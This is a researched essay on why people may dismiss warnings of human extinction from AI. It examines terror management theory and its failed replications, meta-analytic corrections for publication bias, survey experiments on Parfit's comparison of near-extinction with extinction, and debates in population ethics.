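The evidence that thoughts of death trigger a defence comes mainly from experiments like those with the judges and the essays, so its strength depends on whether those results replicate.

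The least certain step is that people would defend themselves by rejecting the warning. Proximal defences could lead to this most directly, because denying a danger is one way to stop thinking about it. The people Joep Meindertsma met, who conceded the argument but preferred not to look into it, fit this description well. But people also put off opening a worrying bill, so this kind of avoidance doesn't require a fear of death. Proximal defences can also lead people to tackle a danger, as the exercise experiment shows. Denial may be more tempting with AI because an ordinary person can go running but can't do much about a research laboratory. That is plausible, but it makes powerlessness at least as important as fear.

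Distal defences would lead to dismissal only in people whose worldview conflicts with the warning. After thinking about death, someone who takes pride in technological progress might reject the warning more firmly, while someone who has always distrusted technology companies might find it more convincing. *Death and end times* (Routledge, Abeyta and Roylance, 2018) found a similar split in religious beliefs about the apocalypse. Reminders of death strengthened those beliefs in people higher in religious fundamentalism and weakened them in people lower in it.

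### Climate change and other predictions of the end

The closest parallel involving a real threat is climate change. King and Williamson (2024), in *The Existential Threat of Climate Change*, reminded 273 college-age participants of either death or climate change. Both reminders made participants less favourable towards protecting the environment and more hostile to outsiders. The theory would predict this if a climate warning worked like a reminder of death and made people reject the cause behind it. But the study is only a conference poster, and people can care less about the environment without denying that the climate is changing.

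*It's the End of the World and I Feel Fine* (Lifshin, Greenberg and colleagues, 2016) tested resistance to a prediction of extinction more directly. In five studies, participants read an article presenting scientific evidence for the coming end of humanity. People who firmly believed in an immortal soul resisted the article less than people who didn't. This fits the theory, because someone who expects to live on in another world loses less if this one ends. As Levesque (2016) reports in *Belief in the immortal soul*, the second study also included an unrelated scientific article. Believers and non-believers accepted that one about equally, so a greater general trust in science doesn't explain why believers resisted the extinction article less.

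The later studies suggest that people's own death may not be their main concern. Lifshin and colleagues found that believers became more resistant to the article after thinking about symbolic immortality, such as the mark they would leave on the world. In the fourth study, of 144 participants, believers agreed with it less after thinking about symbolic immortality than after thinking about death or dental pain.

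In the final study, the researchers set the end of humanity 50 to 200 years in the future so that readers would not picture it killing their families or even their grandchildren. Thinking about symbolic immortality still made believers more resistant. If that is right, people may reject a warning of extinction because extinction threatens what they hope to leave behind, even if they don't expect it to harm anyone they know. The samples were small, though, with only about 20 people in each group after about 80 were divided by both their beliefs and what they had been thinking about.

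### Why the theory also predicts the opposite

Extinction would end every family, nation, work of art and memory, and therefore every form of symbolic immortality. People who take comfort in these things have a strong reason to protect humanity's future. Under terror management theory, they could either refuse to believe the warning, as some of Lifshin's participants seem to have done, or try to prevent the disaster.

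Some evidence suggests that thinking about death makes people care more about the future. In *Thinking about Death Reduces Delay Discounting*, 118 participants chose between $50 immediately and a larger sum in three months. People who had thought about their own death were willing to wait for $66.67, while people who had thought about dental pain wanted more. Three months is very short compared with the future of a species, but the result does not fit the idea that fear of death makes people live for the present.

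A third possibility is that thoughts of extinction may weaken people's defence of their worldview. In *Apocalypse Now*, Rihs, Brodwolf and Mast (2025) showed participants an apocalyptic, a merely destructive or a neutral video, and also reminded some of them of death. People who received both the apocalyptic video and the reminder had death most readily in mind, but they defended their worldview less. The destructive video did not have this effect, according to the researchers' conference poster, *Thoughts of Human Extinction under Mortality Salience Reduce Worldview Defense* (2024). Their explanation is that defending a culture gives people little comfort if nobody will be left to continue it.

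If that holds for AI, distal defences are a poor explanation of why people dismiss extinction in particular, because thinking about extinction weakens them. Rihs and colleagues also interpret the increase in thoughts of death as a sign of stronger proximal defences. But death-thought accessibility measures only whether death is on someone's mind, and a high score could just as easily mean that the person tried to suppress the thought and failed. The reported results also concern loyalty to a worldview, and people can become less loyal to their culture without changing their minds about whether the world will end.

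A theory that can explain denial, activism and a loss of interest in one's own culture is hard to prove wrong. To test it, researchers would have to predict how different people will respond, based for instance on whether they believe in a soul, what they think of technology, and whether they think they can do anything about the danger.

### No direct test with AI

No published experiment appears to have tested whether warnings of extinction from AI make people think about their own death, or whether such thoughts lead them to reject the warning. The Oregon Research Institute's project *The End of the World*, which began in May 2025, describes the existing literature on public attitudes to extinction as "scanty" and plans national surveys and experiments with different messages about the risk.

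Researchers could test directly whether fear of death causes dismissal by having half of the participants write about death and half about dental pain. Within each half, some would then read that AI may kill everyone, and the others that AI may permanently take control without killing anyone. If fear of death causes dismissal, writing about death should reduce belief in the extinction warning more than belief in the other one. Comparing belief in the two warnings alone would prove little, because people might find extinction harder to believe for reasons unrelated to fear of death. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between the two reductions, the researchers would need about 785 people in each of the four groups, or more than 3,100 in total, compared with 144 in Lifshin's largest reported study.

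## Do the experiments on reminders of death replicate?

Without a direct test on warnings about AI, the case for terror management theory depends on whether reminders of death change people's attitudes to other things. For years, it seemed clear that they did. *Two decades of terror management theory* (Burke, Martens and Faucher, 2010) is a meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies. It found a large average effect of mortality salience, or being reminded of death (*d* = 0.82), according to *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* (Sætrevik and Sjåstad, 2022). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen person who had written about death would show a stronger response than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 72% of the time.

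The studies behind this average were small, though. Sætrevik and Sjåstad's figures imply that a typical experiment had about 23 people in each group. With so few people, a difference has to reach a *d* of about 0.6 to be statistically significant. If reminders of death had no effect and journals published only significant results in the predicted direction, the published studies would still show an average effect of about 0.7. How strongly the average of 0.82 supports a real effect therefore depends on how many null results went unpublished.

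Researchers also had a lot of freedom in how they ran these experiments. About 80% of the experiments used the same two written questions about death, but the outcome measured afterwards varied, as did the number of tasks, if any, between the reminder and the measurement. Few researchers made their data public.

### Many Labs 4

*Many Labs 4* (Klein, Cook and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known attempt to repeat the basic result. It used the 1994 experiment in which Americans rated the writers of a pro-American and an anti-American essay. Its main aim was to find out whether a replication works better when the original researchers help design it.

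Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, three members of the team, describe the design in an account for the Center for Open Science. The team recruited 21 laboratories across the United States and randomly assigned about half to work "in house". These labs knew which study to replicate but had to design their own version from the published article, without asking any expert. The other labs followed an "author-advised" procedure that included suggestions and informal tips from several of the original authors.

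Neither version reproduced the effect, so the team could not say whether expert advice helps. The 2019 preprint of *Many Labs 4*, by Klein, Cook and colleagues, covered all 21 labs and 2,220 participants. For the published version they applied stricter rules, which left 17 labs and 1,550 participants. One of the reported analyses gave an effect of *g* = 0.07, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) from −0.03 to 0.17. That interval rules out an effect near 0.82, but a very small positive effect remains possible.

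The timing may have affected the results. The labs collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, and at least one of the original authors said they would not have run the study then. Perhaps an essay praising America no longer expressed a worldview that most American students shared. Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff tried to address this concern, and they accept that the effect might appear only in certain political climates. But if the effect disappears during a tense election, it is a poor explanation of how people in many countries respond to news about AI.

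### The dispute over exclusions

Three supporters of the theory, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, replied in 2020 that the team had broken its own preregistered plan. They said the plan required at least 40 participants in each group, and therefore 80 in each lab, but the preprint had included smaller labs. When they kept only the studies that met this minimum, they found a significant effect in the predicted direction. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues (2023) recount the dispute in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*.

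The objection is serious, since a preregistered plan only helps if researchers follow it. But the plan was open to more than one reading. Hoogeveen and colleagues identified five separate choices:

- whether to include everyone, only white participants born in the United States, or only those who also identified strongly with America;
- how large a lab had to be;
- whether to include the in-house labs;
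- whether to keep data that some in-house labs had collected before the lead team posted its preregistration;
- whether the rules about participants should apply to the in-house labs as well.

These choices produce 45 sets of data, and Hoogeveen and colleagues analysed them all. They compared the hypotheses using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are ten times as probable if reminders of death do nothing as they are if reminders have the same positive effect in every lab. A value below 1 favours the effect.

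| Rules for including data | Labs | Participants | Estimated effect (95% interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published version, all participants | 17 | 1,544 | 0.02 (−0.12 to 0.16) | 5.4 |
| Critics' rules, all participants | 7 | 699 | 0.08 (−0.12 to 0.28) | 2.2 |
| Critics' rules, strong American identity only | 7 | 225 | 0.18 (−0.12 to 0.49) | 0.8 |
| Reanalysts' preferred rules, all participants | 21 | 2,211 | 0.01 (−0.11 to 0.12) | 10.3 |
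| Reanalysts' preferred rules, white and US-born only | 16 | 983 | −0.04 (−0.20 to 0.12) | 14.0 |

The critics' rules do produce larger estimates, but the strictest version excludes about 90% of the participants, and the remaining 225 are too few to settle the question. The last row of the table is also evidence against their argument. If the effect appears mainly in people whose worldview the essays really threaten, then white participants born in the United States should have shown it, but the 983 in that analysis showed a very slight difference in the opposite direction.

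Of the 45 analyses, 43 favoured no effect. The two exceptions favoured an effect by factors of only 1.5 and 1.7, and each used less than half of the data. Hoogeveen and colleagues then repeated the analyses with different assumptions about how large an effect to expect and how much it would vary. Only 12 of the resulting 180 analyses favoured an effect.

They also found hardly any sign that the effect differed between labs. This counts against the idea that the mortality salience effect appears only when skilled researchers run the experiment, since some labs should then have found noticeably larger effects than others. The Bayes factors in the main analysis compared no effect with a small-to-medium effect of around 0.4. However, data that are strong evidence against 0.4 can be very weak evidence about whether the true effect is zero or 0.05.

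### Other failed replications

Many Labs 4 used one design in one country, but other teams have had similar results. Sætrevik and Sjåstad preregistered two experiments. In the first, about 100 Norwegian psychology students wrote about death or toothache in a laboratory and later rated essays for and against Norway. The students who had written about death were very slightly less patriotic than the others (by 0.04 standard deviations). They were also no keener on democratic values, which the researchers had measured because people can defend democracy without being hostile to foreigners.

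The second experiment had 784 American participants, recruited online in July 2019, and used the traditional essays about the United States. It had about an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.2. On the patriotism scale, the death group averaged 1.15 and the toothache group 1.17. Inattention is unlikely to explain the similar averages, because 98% of participants gave relevant answers to the questions about death or toothache.

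Sætrevik and Sjåstad asked people how they would share out a lottery prize, and the results show how easily a small study can mislead. In the Norwegian experiment, the group reminded of death allotted more to friends and charities than the control group did, 23.1% against 16.9%. The difference was not significant, but it was in the direction the theory predicts, since generosity is one way to be remembered. In the larger American experiment, the group reminded of death allotted significantly less than the control group.

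Schindler and colleagues tried to give the theory a fairer test in *Defending one's worldviews under mortality salience*. They thought earlier replications had neglected important details, so they first checked that their essays confirmed or opposed the worldview of students at a German university. They then ran two preregistered laboratory studies, with 131 and 276 participants, and a third study with 1,356. The third was a registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan before data collection. They found no significant effect in any of the three. The pooled effect was *g* = 0.09, which narrowly missed significance (p = .058), and their Bayesian analyses favoured no effect.

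The pooled estimate is very close to the 0.07 from Many Labs 4. Both projects' results are consistent with either a true effect of somewhat under 0.1 or no effect.

Treger, Benau and Timko (2023), in *Not so terrifying after all?*, also used standard procedures and could not reproduce the basic patterns. Their pooled effects did not differ significantly from zero, although they think online recruitment or cultural change might explain this. Hayes and Schimel got a rare positive result in 2018, when working on death-related words lowered people's self-esteem in their preregistered online experiment. But Sætrevik and Sjåstad point out that the effect appeared only after Hayes and Schimel excluded some participants in a way they had not preregistered.

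### Reminders do bring death to mind

One part of the theory has replicated. Rife and colleagues tested whether writing about death makes death-related words come to mind more easily, using 3,447 students at 22 labs in 11 countries. After the usual writing task about death or dental pain, some students went straight to a word task, while others first read a short news article about a renovated hotel.

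In the word-fragment version of the task, the students who had written about death produced on average 0.17 more death-related words, out of a possible six, than the dental-pain group (95% interval 0.06 to 0.29). This is a small effect, a bit under 0.2 standard deviations. Only two of the 22 labs would have detected this effect from their own data alone.

Among students who had written about death, those who read the hotel article as a delay produced 0.2 fewer death-related words than those who did not, although the theory predicts that a delay increases the number.

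*Implications of the Death-Thought-Suppression-and-Rebound Assumption*, a comment in the same journal, says that researchers added the theory's account of timing after the fact. In that account, people suppress thoughts of death at first and the thoughts return later. The comment argues that the contradiction is too serious for the researchers to ignore. They could drop the delay and look for worldview defence immediately after the reminder, as Rife and colleagues suggest, but they would then need a new explanation for all the published studies that found the effect only after a delay.

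Together, Rife's project and Many Labs 4 suggest that people who write about death do think about it a little more, but don't defend their culture as a result. However, Rife and colleagues note that the reminder may have been too weak, and another published comment develops this argument. If defences start only when thoughts of death are fairly strong, a reminder that takes people from "hardly at all" to "slightly" won't trigger them, however reliably it has that effect.

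The argument is hard to rule out, because neither of the two projects measured both death-related thoughts and worldview defence. The pandemic may also have weakened the reminder's effect in Rife's study. The labs collected their data over roughly a year from spring 2020, when many people in the dental-pain group were probably already thinking about death.

But the argument fits badly with the rest of the theory's evidence. The writing task is the same one that produced the original large effects. And if words flashed too briefly to notice can set off a defence, as the subliminal experiments seemed to show, then several minutes of writing about one's own death should too. The argument also makes it harder to use the theory to explain reactions to AI. Reading a news report about superintelligence is much less demanding than writing an essay on what will happen to your body when you die. If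 the essay is too weak to trigger a defence, the news report probably is too.

### A critic who believes in the effect

The social psychologist Roy Baumeister has argued with terror management theorists for more than three decades and still rejects their broader conclusions. But he is confident that mortality salience is real, because his own laboratory has reproduced its effects more than a dozen times. His testimony is more valuable because he has no obvious motive to defend a rival theory.

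Baumeister argues that the replications failed because projects with many labs are bad at engaging their participants. He and his co-authors count four clear successes and 27 failures among 36 such projects in social psychology. They often found signs that participants were not involved in the task, such as large amounts of discarded data. People who rush through an online question about their own death may not feel anything.

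This could well have affected the online studies. It is a less convincing explanation for the German and Norwegian students, who took part in laboratories and still showed no reliable effect. A dozen successes are also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts there were. If the true effect were 0.37 and each experiment had 28 people per group, a laboratory would need about 44 attempts to get 12 significant results. With larger samples, it would need considerably fewer. Baumeister's experience is a good reason to run a preregistered study in his laboratory with his methods, but it cannot replace one.

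### Correcting for the missing studies

The replications cover only a few designs, most of which use essays about a person's country, but the published research covers hundreds of other outcomes. Chen, Benjamin and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the Terror of Publication Bias*, therefore collected between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis, and tried to estimate what they would show if null results were not missing. The several correction methods they used gave conflicting results.

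Publication bias inflates the results of small studies most. PET-PEESE tries to correct for this by fitting a line to how the effect changes with study size, then extending the line to an imaginary study with no sampling error. It works best if all the studies share roughly the same true effect. Here it gave an average of −0.11, which would mean that reminders of death slightly reduce the predicted responses, and hardly anyone believes that. Chen and colleagues note that the method can underestimate an effect when publication bias combines with selective analysis, and both are likely in this research.

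Selection models estimate how much less often non-significant results get published, then give more weight to the ones that were published to make up for the missing ones. They gave an average effect of *g* = 0.36, or *r* = .18. The models assume that the true effects of different studies follow a bell curve, and the curve they estimated was extremely wide, running from −1.05 to 1.77. So the same reminder might have a huge effect in one study and a large opposite effect in another.

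A third method, WAAP-WLS, averages only the studies large enough to have adequate statistical power, on the assumption that they are less biased. It also gave a significant positive effect, but few studies qualify when research relies on small samples.

P-curve uses only the significant results. If there is no effect, their p-values should be spread evenly, but if the effect is real, very low values (such as .001) should be much more common than values just under .05. The published p-values suggested a real effect, with average power of about 25%. But p-curve assumes that all the studies have the same power, so a few extreme results can distort it.

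Z-curve, which allows power to differ between studies, gave an estimated average power of 19% for the studies with significant results. For all the studies researchers ran, including unpublished ones, the estimate was 8%, with an interval from 5% to 17%. The method is based on the assumption that selection for significance is the only distortion, so it doesn't account for researchers who tried several analyses until one gave a significant result.

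Chen and colleagues concluded that some of the studies must have found real effects, but that most had low statistical power and many individual findings may be false. They advised anyone planning a replication to expect an effect of about *r* = .18. An earlier preregistered paper with the same main title, *Managing the terror of publication bias*, applied p-curve to 860 studies and found that those with several delays between the reminder and the outcome had more power. That supports the theorists' usual procedure, but it is hard to reconcile with the finding that thoughts of death fade while people read about a hotel.

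### Could the true effect be zero?

Ulrich Schimmack, a psychologist at the University of Toronto, draws a much harsher conclusion from the same studies. He helped to develop z-curve, so he has a stake in which method people trust. In *R.I.P Terror Management*, a post on his blog Replication Index, he focuses on the lower end of the 5% to 17% interval for all the studies that researchers ran. If reminders of death never had any effect, 5% of studies would give significant results by chance, so he argues that more than 800 published studies cannot rule out an effect of zero.

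Soto and Schimmack (2026), in *An Average Power Primer*, turn this into an estimate of how many of the significant results could be false. The formula, where *D* is the share of all studies that give a significant result, is:

maximum share of false positives = (1/D − 1) × 0.05/0.95

If researchers ran 1,000 studies and 80 of them (8%) gave significant results, at most about 968 of the 1,000 could have tested effects that do not exist. About 48 of those 968 would be significant by chance, which is 60% of the 80 significant results. Using unrounded figures, Soto and Schimmack estimate this percentage at 57%, with an interval from 26% to 100%.

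This is a worst case. Soto and Schimmack also acknowledge that the average power of the significant studies, 19%, is clearly above what chance would produce. So they do not really contradict Chen and colleagues' view that some of the published effects are real, but nobody knows which ones. Fifteen of the studies reported evidence too strong for chance or selective analysis to explain, but Schimmack warns that mistakes or fraud could also produce such results.

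In a later post on Replication Index, *Managing the Terror of Meta-Analyses*, Schimmack offers a simpler explanation for why the corrections disagreed. He says Chen and colleagues did not use the same numbers for all of them, and entered some *F*-values as *t*-values when estimating effect sizes. In a comparison of two groups, *F* is the square of *t*. With 28 people per group, a *t* of 2.5 means an effect of about 0.67, but mistaking the *F* of 6.25 for a *t* would give an effect of 1.67. The published z-curve used a separate set of numbers without this error.

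When Schimmack applied all the methods to the numbers from the z-curve, most of the disagreement disappeared. The selection model now estimated an average effect of 0.17, z-curve 0.12 and PET 0.05, and the true effects no longer seemed to vary enormously. If he is right about the coding, which other researchers can check because the data are public, the recommended *r* of .18 is at least twice as high as it should be. His corrected estimates are also much closer than 0.37 to the results of the large replications, which is a good reason to take them seriously.

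The same kind of disagreement arose over ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves people with less of it for the next task. According to Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025), PET put the true effect close to zero, while a selection model put it at 0.33. A replication with thousands of participants later failed to find the effect. This one case does not prove that the lower estimate is always right, but it shows that an effect can fail to replicate even after hundreds of significant results and a respectable corrected average.

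### How many people would a good study need?

An *r* of .18 corresponds to a *d* of 2 × 0.18 / √(1 − 0.18²), or about 0.37. A study's expected *t*-value is roughly *d* × √(n/2), where *n* is the number of people in each group, and a result usually needs a *t*-value of about 2 to be significant. Past studies averaged about 28 people per group, according to a passage from Chen and colleagues quoted by Replication Index. Studies of that size have an expected *t*-value of 0.37 × √14, or about 1.4, so their power, or chance of a significant result, is only about 27%. Chen and colleagues suggest 200 people per group, which raises the expected *t*-value to 3.7 and the power to about 95%.

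This advice works only if the effect really is 0.37.

| True effect (*d*) | Where the figure comes from | Power with 28 per group | Power with 200 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.82 | The 2010 meta-analysis | 85% | over 99% |
| 0.37 | The 2025 recommendation | 27% | 95% |
| 0.17 | The selection model on Schimmack's preferred data | 10% | 40% |
| 0.07 | Many Labs 4 | 6% | 11% |

If the true effect is 0.07, a study with 200 people per group will miss it almost nine times in ten. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 3,200 people per group. None of the replications was nearly that large, so they cannot show that the effect is exactly zero. The table also shows that the original studies, with 28 people per group, had not much better than a one in four chance of a significant result on any plausible estimate from the recent work. Yet Soto and Schimmack report that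 more than 90% of published results in this field are significant. Most of the failures must have gone unpublished, or researchers must have analysed their data in different ways until they got a significant result.

### How much dismissal could this explain?

An average effect of 0.07 or 0.17 on worldview defence is too small to account for much of the public's reaction to AI. Suppose that half of all people would dismiss a warning of extinction if it did not make them think of death, and that thinking of death moves everyone towards dismissal by the full effect. An effect of 0.07 would then raise the share who dismiss the warning from 50% to about 53%, and 0.17 would raise it to about 57%. These assumptions favour the theory, because some people's worldviews would lead them to take the warning more seriously.

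The average might hide stronger effects in particular people or circumstances. One long-standing proposal is that reminders of death make people follow whichever social norm they have in mind. If so, an engineer at a company that prizes optimism might dismiss a warning about AI, while a colleague who had just heard a talk on safety might accept it. Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2023), in *Do salient social norms moderate mortality salience effects?*, pooled 64 results on this proposal and found an effect of *g* = 0.34. After the team, which included Burke, who had led the 2010 meta-analysis, corrected for bias, the estimates ranged from −0.36 to 0.15, and several were no longer significant. So the more flexible version of the theory, which would be most useful for explaining why people react differently to AI, has no firmer support than the simple one.

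Lifshin and colleagues' experiments on predictions of extinction were also too small to settle much. With about 20 people in each group, even a true effect of 0.37 standard deviations had only about a 21% chance of reaching significance. There is very little evidence for their idea that people reject extinction because it threatens their legacy, but it may still be right, since nobody has published a large replication that failed.

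Nearly all of these replications test distal defences. They provide almost no evidence about proximal ones, such as changing the subject when somebody mentions that AI might kill everyone. That reaction could easily be common, but fear of death isn't needed to explain it, since people also put off opening bills.

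## Do people see extinction as far worse than a catastrophe with survivors?

People could give extinction a low priority even if they didn't fear death. They may believe that everyone dying would be only somewhat worse than a disaster with survivors, so a warning about AI sounds to them like one more warning of a terrible disaster. The philosopher Derek Parfit suspected that most people believe this. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills 100%.

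Hardly anyone disputes that peace is better than the death of 99% of people, which is in turn better than the death of everyone. Parfit asked which of the two differences is greater. He thought it was the difference between 99% and everyone, as Schubert recounts in the blog post *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, but he expected most people to disagree.

Someone who cares only about the number of deaths and someone who cares mainly about humanity's future will both rank the death of everyone as the worst outcome, so a simple ranking would not reveal their disagreement. If a catastrophe killed 80% of a population of eight billion, 6.4 billion people would die, and killing the survivors as well would add 1.6 billion deaths. Someone who counts only deaths would therefore consider the first 6.4 billion deaths four times as bad as the remaining 1.6 billion.

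Someone who also counts the people who would otherwise have been born may reach the opposite answer, because survivors can have descendants. If a life that never begins matters as much as a life cut short, 4.8 billion lost future lives are enough to tip the balance. At current birth rates, the world has that many births in less than 40 years. (This ignores the births that the smaller catastrophe would also prevent.)

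### What people answered

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in a paper also called *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, were the first to test Parfit's prediction. They began by asking 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said yes. On a scale from 1 to 7, these participants rated how strongly they felt that humanity needs to prevent it at 6.0 on average. They also leaned towards the view that reducing the risk deserves funding more than education, health care and social security do (5.4, where 4 is neutral).

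For the main experiment, Schubert and colleagues replaced Parfit's "peace" with "no catastrophe" because peace has pleasant associations, left the cause of the catastrophe open, and lowered the share of people killed from 99% to 80% so that recovery would seem more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked no catastrophe best and the death of everyone worst then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. The researchers counted people who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

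The 1,251 British participants each read one of five versions, chosen at random. In the control version, 213 people gave the expected ranking, and 50 of them (23%) found extinction uniquely bad. Parfit had correctly predicted that most people would not.

The other four versions were meant to find out why. Schubert and colleagues suspected that people feel so strongly for the victims that they think mostly about the immediate deaths. In one version, the catastrophe therefore killed zebras, because the researchers assumed people would feel less for them. In another, it killed nobody but left 80% or 100% of people unable to have children. A third kept the human deaths but added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, namely that humanity could recover from many deaths and go on to a long future, but would have no future if everyone died.

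In the last version, humanity would reach a utopia if it avoided extinction, even after losing 80% of its people. It would live for a very long time without war, crime or depression. If everyone died, all human knowledge and culture would disappear forever.

Schubert and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 855 Americans. The table shows how many people found extinction uniquely bad. The "everyone" columns also include participants who gave a different ranking and were not asked the second question, counting them as not finding extinction uniquely bad.

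| Version | UK, expected ranking only | UK, everyone | US, expected ranking only | US, everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23% | 19% | 19% | 16% |
| Zebras | 44% | 40% | 35% | 32% |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 38% | 29% | 26% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | 39% | 33% |
| Utopian future | 77% | 67% | 67% | 60% |

Among the people who gave the expected ranking, every difference from the control version was statistically significant except the one for sterilisation in the United States (p = .059). That figure includes a correction that makes the test more cautious, and without it p would be about .04. Two of the test statistics printed for the British sample are too small for the counts beside them, but the correct values would strengthen the evidence for those differences.

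The researchers also gave the control and utopian versions to 196 Oxford students. Of those who gave the expected ranking, 37% found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 77% did in the utopian version. A third of the control group ranked the outcomes differently, and including them lowers the 37% to 24%.

In a final study, Schubert and colleagues recruited readers of the *Effective Altruism Newsletter* and members of related social media groups. They kept the 71 who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause and passed an attention check. Among those who gave the expected ranking, 24 of 28 (86%) found extinction uniquely bad in the control version and 35 of 37 (95%) did in the utopian version.

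The people most worried about existential risk answer Parfit's question very differently from the general public. The researchers suggest that this judgment may be a key motive for working on the problem. That's plausible, but people could also acquire the judgment after getting involved. Parfit's comparison is well known among those who write about extinction, so some of the 71 had probably already seen it and his answer.

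### Do people neglect the future, or follow the prompt?

People can think extinction is much worse than near-extinction without being counted as finding it "uniquely bad". Someone who scores no catastrophe at 0, the death of 80% at −50, and the death of everyone at −95 thinks extinction is nearly twice as bad as near-extinction. She would still be counted in the majority, because the 45-point difference between the two catastrophes is smaller than the 50-point difference between no catastrophe and near-extinction. Schubert and colleagues write that people find near-extinction "almost as bad" as extinction, but their data can't establish that, because participants reported only which difference was greater, not by how much.

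The control version also doesn't specify what happens after 80% of people die. Someone who doubts that the survivors could rebuild might choose the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying because they care about the long term and think most of the future would already be lost.

Reminding people of the long-term consequences removes some of this doubt. In both countries, the reminder more than doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad. With no one excluded, the British share still rose from 19% to 39%, so the exclusions don't explain the result. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people often fail to think about the long term unless something prompts them to. In the blog post, Schubert says lay people's views on this subject may be relatively unstable, partly because most have hardly thought about it.

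The reminder was one-sided, though. It told participants to remember the long-term consequences, with those words in bold, and then explained why extinction would be different. Nobody read a matching reminder about the billions of people who would die in the smaller catastrophe. Some participants may have guessed which answer the researchers expected and given it. A fairer test would remind one group of the immediate deaths, another of the long-term future and a third of both. If the third group answered like the second, that would be good evidence that people give the future more weight once they think about it.

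Even with the prompt, among participants who gave the expected ranking, half of the British and 61% of the Americans said that the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. Some may have skimmed the text, but others presumably read that extinction would end humanity's future and didn't think this mattered more than 6.4 billion deaths.

The sterilisation version raises a similar problem for the idea that people are preoccupied with death and suffering. Nobody dies in it, so the outcomes differ mainly in whether there will be future generations. Yet 53% of the British and 71% of the Americans judged the difference between no catastrophe and 80% sterilised to be greater than the difference between 80% and 100%. They may have been thinking of the grief of billions of people who could no longer have children, and may also have been applying a simple rule that 80 is more than 20. Scope insensitivity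 would make the last 20% seem smaller still.

Another reason the zebra version is hard to interpret is that many people care about wild animals mainly as species and hardly at all as individuals. The answers may reflect that attitude, rather than how people would judge human extinction if they felt less for the victims.

Compared with the reminder, the utopian version promised a wonderful future, guaranteed that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, and mentioned the loss of all knowledge and culture. Schubert and colleagues attribute the extra effect to the quality of the future, but any of these three differences could have contributed.

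But there is other evidence that the quality of the future matters to people. In the first study, participants who expected a better future tended to think extinction would be worse (*r* = 0.51, a strong correlation for a survey). On average, participants expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

People who did better on the Cognitive Reflection Test were also more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. The test uses short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer to measure whether people check their first thought. The researchers take the result as a hint that careful thinking leads people to Parfit's view. But the link is weak. The paper reports an odds ratio of 1.2 for the Americans and 1.6 for the British, which is probably a misprint for 1.16. If these ratios are per correct answer, one more correct answer would go with a rise from, say, a 40% chance of finding extinction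 uniquely bad to about 44%. The analysis also pooled all five versions, so reflective people may just have read the longer prompts more carefully.

The samples were not representative of either country. The British participants came from Prolific, and only 35% of them were women. This matters more for the claim that about a fifth or a quarter of the public finds extinction uniquely bad than for the comparisons between versions, which were assigned at random.

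No independent team appears to have published a replication of the three-outcome comparison, but Schubert and colleagues preregistered the British and American studies, repeated the main result in three samples, and supported it with five supplementary studies. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues confirmed that about two-thirds of people call extinction bad, but they didn't repeat Parfit's question, and Caviola also worked on the Schubert paper.

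### Is the majority making a mistake?

The argument that the last 20% matters most begins with the claim that it is good for happy people to exist, including people who would not otherwise have been born. If so, extinction is bad both because it kills people and because it prevents future happy lives, and the size of that second loss depends on how many people would have lived.

That number could be enormous. Schubert and colleagues quote Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate that the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length, more than a million times the number of people alive today. The Australian politician Andrew Leigh made a similar case in a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), citing an estimate that there could be a billion billion future people for each of the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far. With numbers this large, the argument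 holds even if the survivors of a catastrophe would have only a small chance of recovering. A one in a thousand chance of reaching Bostrom's future would amount to 10¹³ lives on average, about 1,500 times the deaths in the smaller catastrophe.

This works only if most of those lives would be good. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh, 2024) examines an argument by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew that allows for the possibility that they would be bad. If humanity survives, its future could be long and happy, middling, or long and miserable, and extinction rules out the miserable one. Suppose that survival has a 65% chance of leading to a future worth 100 and a 35% chance of one worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The average value of survival is 30, so survival looks better. But a cautious person who gives bad outcomes twice the weight would value survival at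 65 − 70 = −5, so extinction would look better to them.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh reject the conclusion that anyone should therefore hasten extinction. A cautious person could work directly against the things that might make the future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. If making a good future more likely and making extinction more likely would reduce the chance of a miserable future equally, the first is better, however cautious one is. They add that people are very unlikely to die out voluntarily, and that violent means such as a great-power war could bring about a long miserable future. The value of survival still depends on what the future will be like, so someone who expects a mediocre future has less reason to think that losing it would be worse than the deaths of 6.4 billion people.

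Many philosophers object to the argument's starting point. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and a person who never exists isn't deprived of anything. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's remark that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Extinction would still be horrific on this view, because it would kill everyone alive. But the deaths of the last 20% would add 1.6 billion to the 6.4 billion already dead, so the majority's answer to Parfit's question would be correct.

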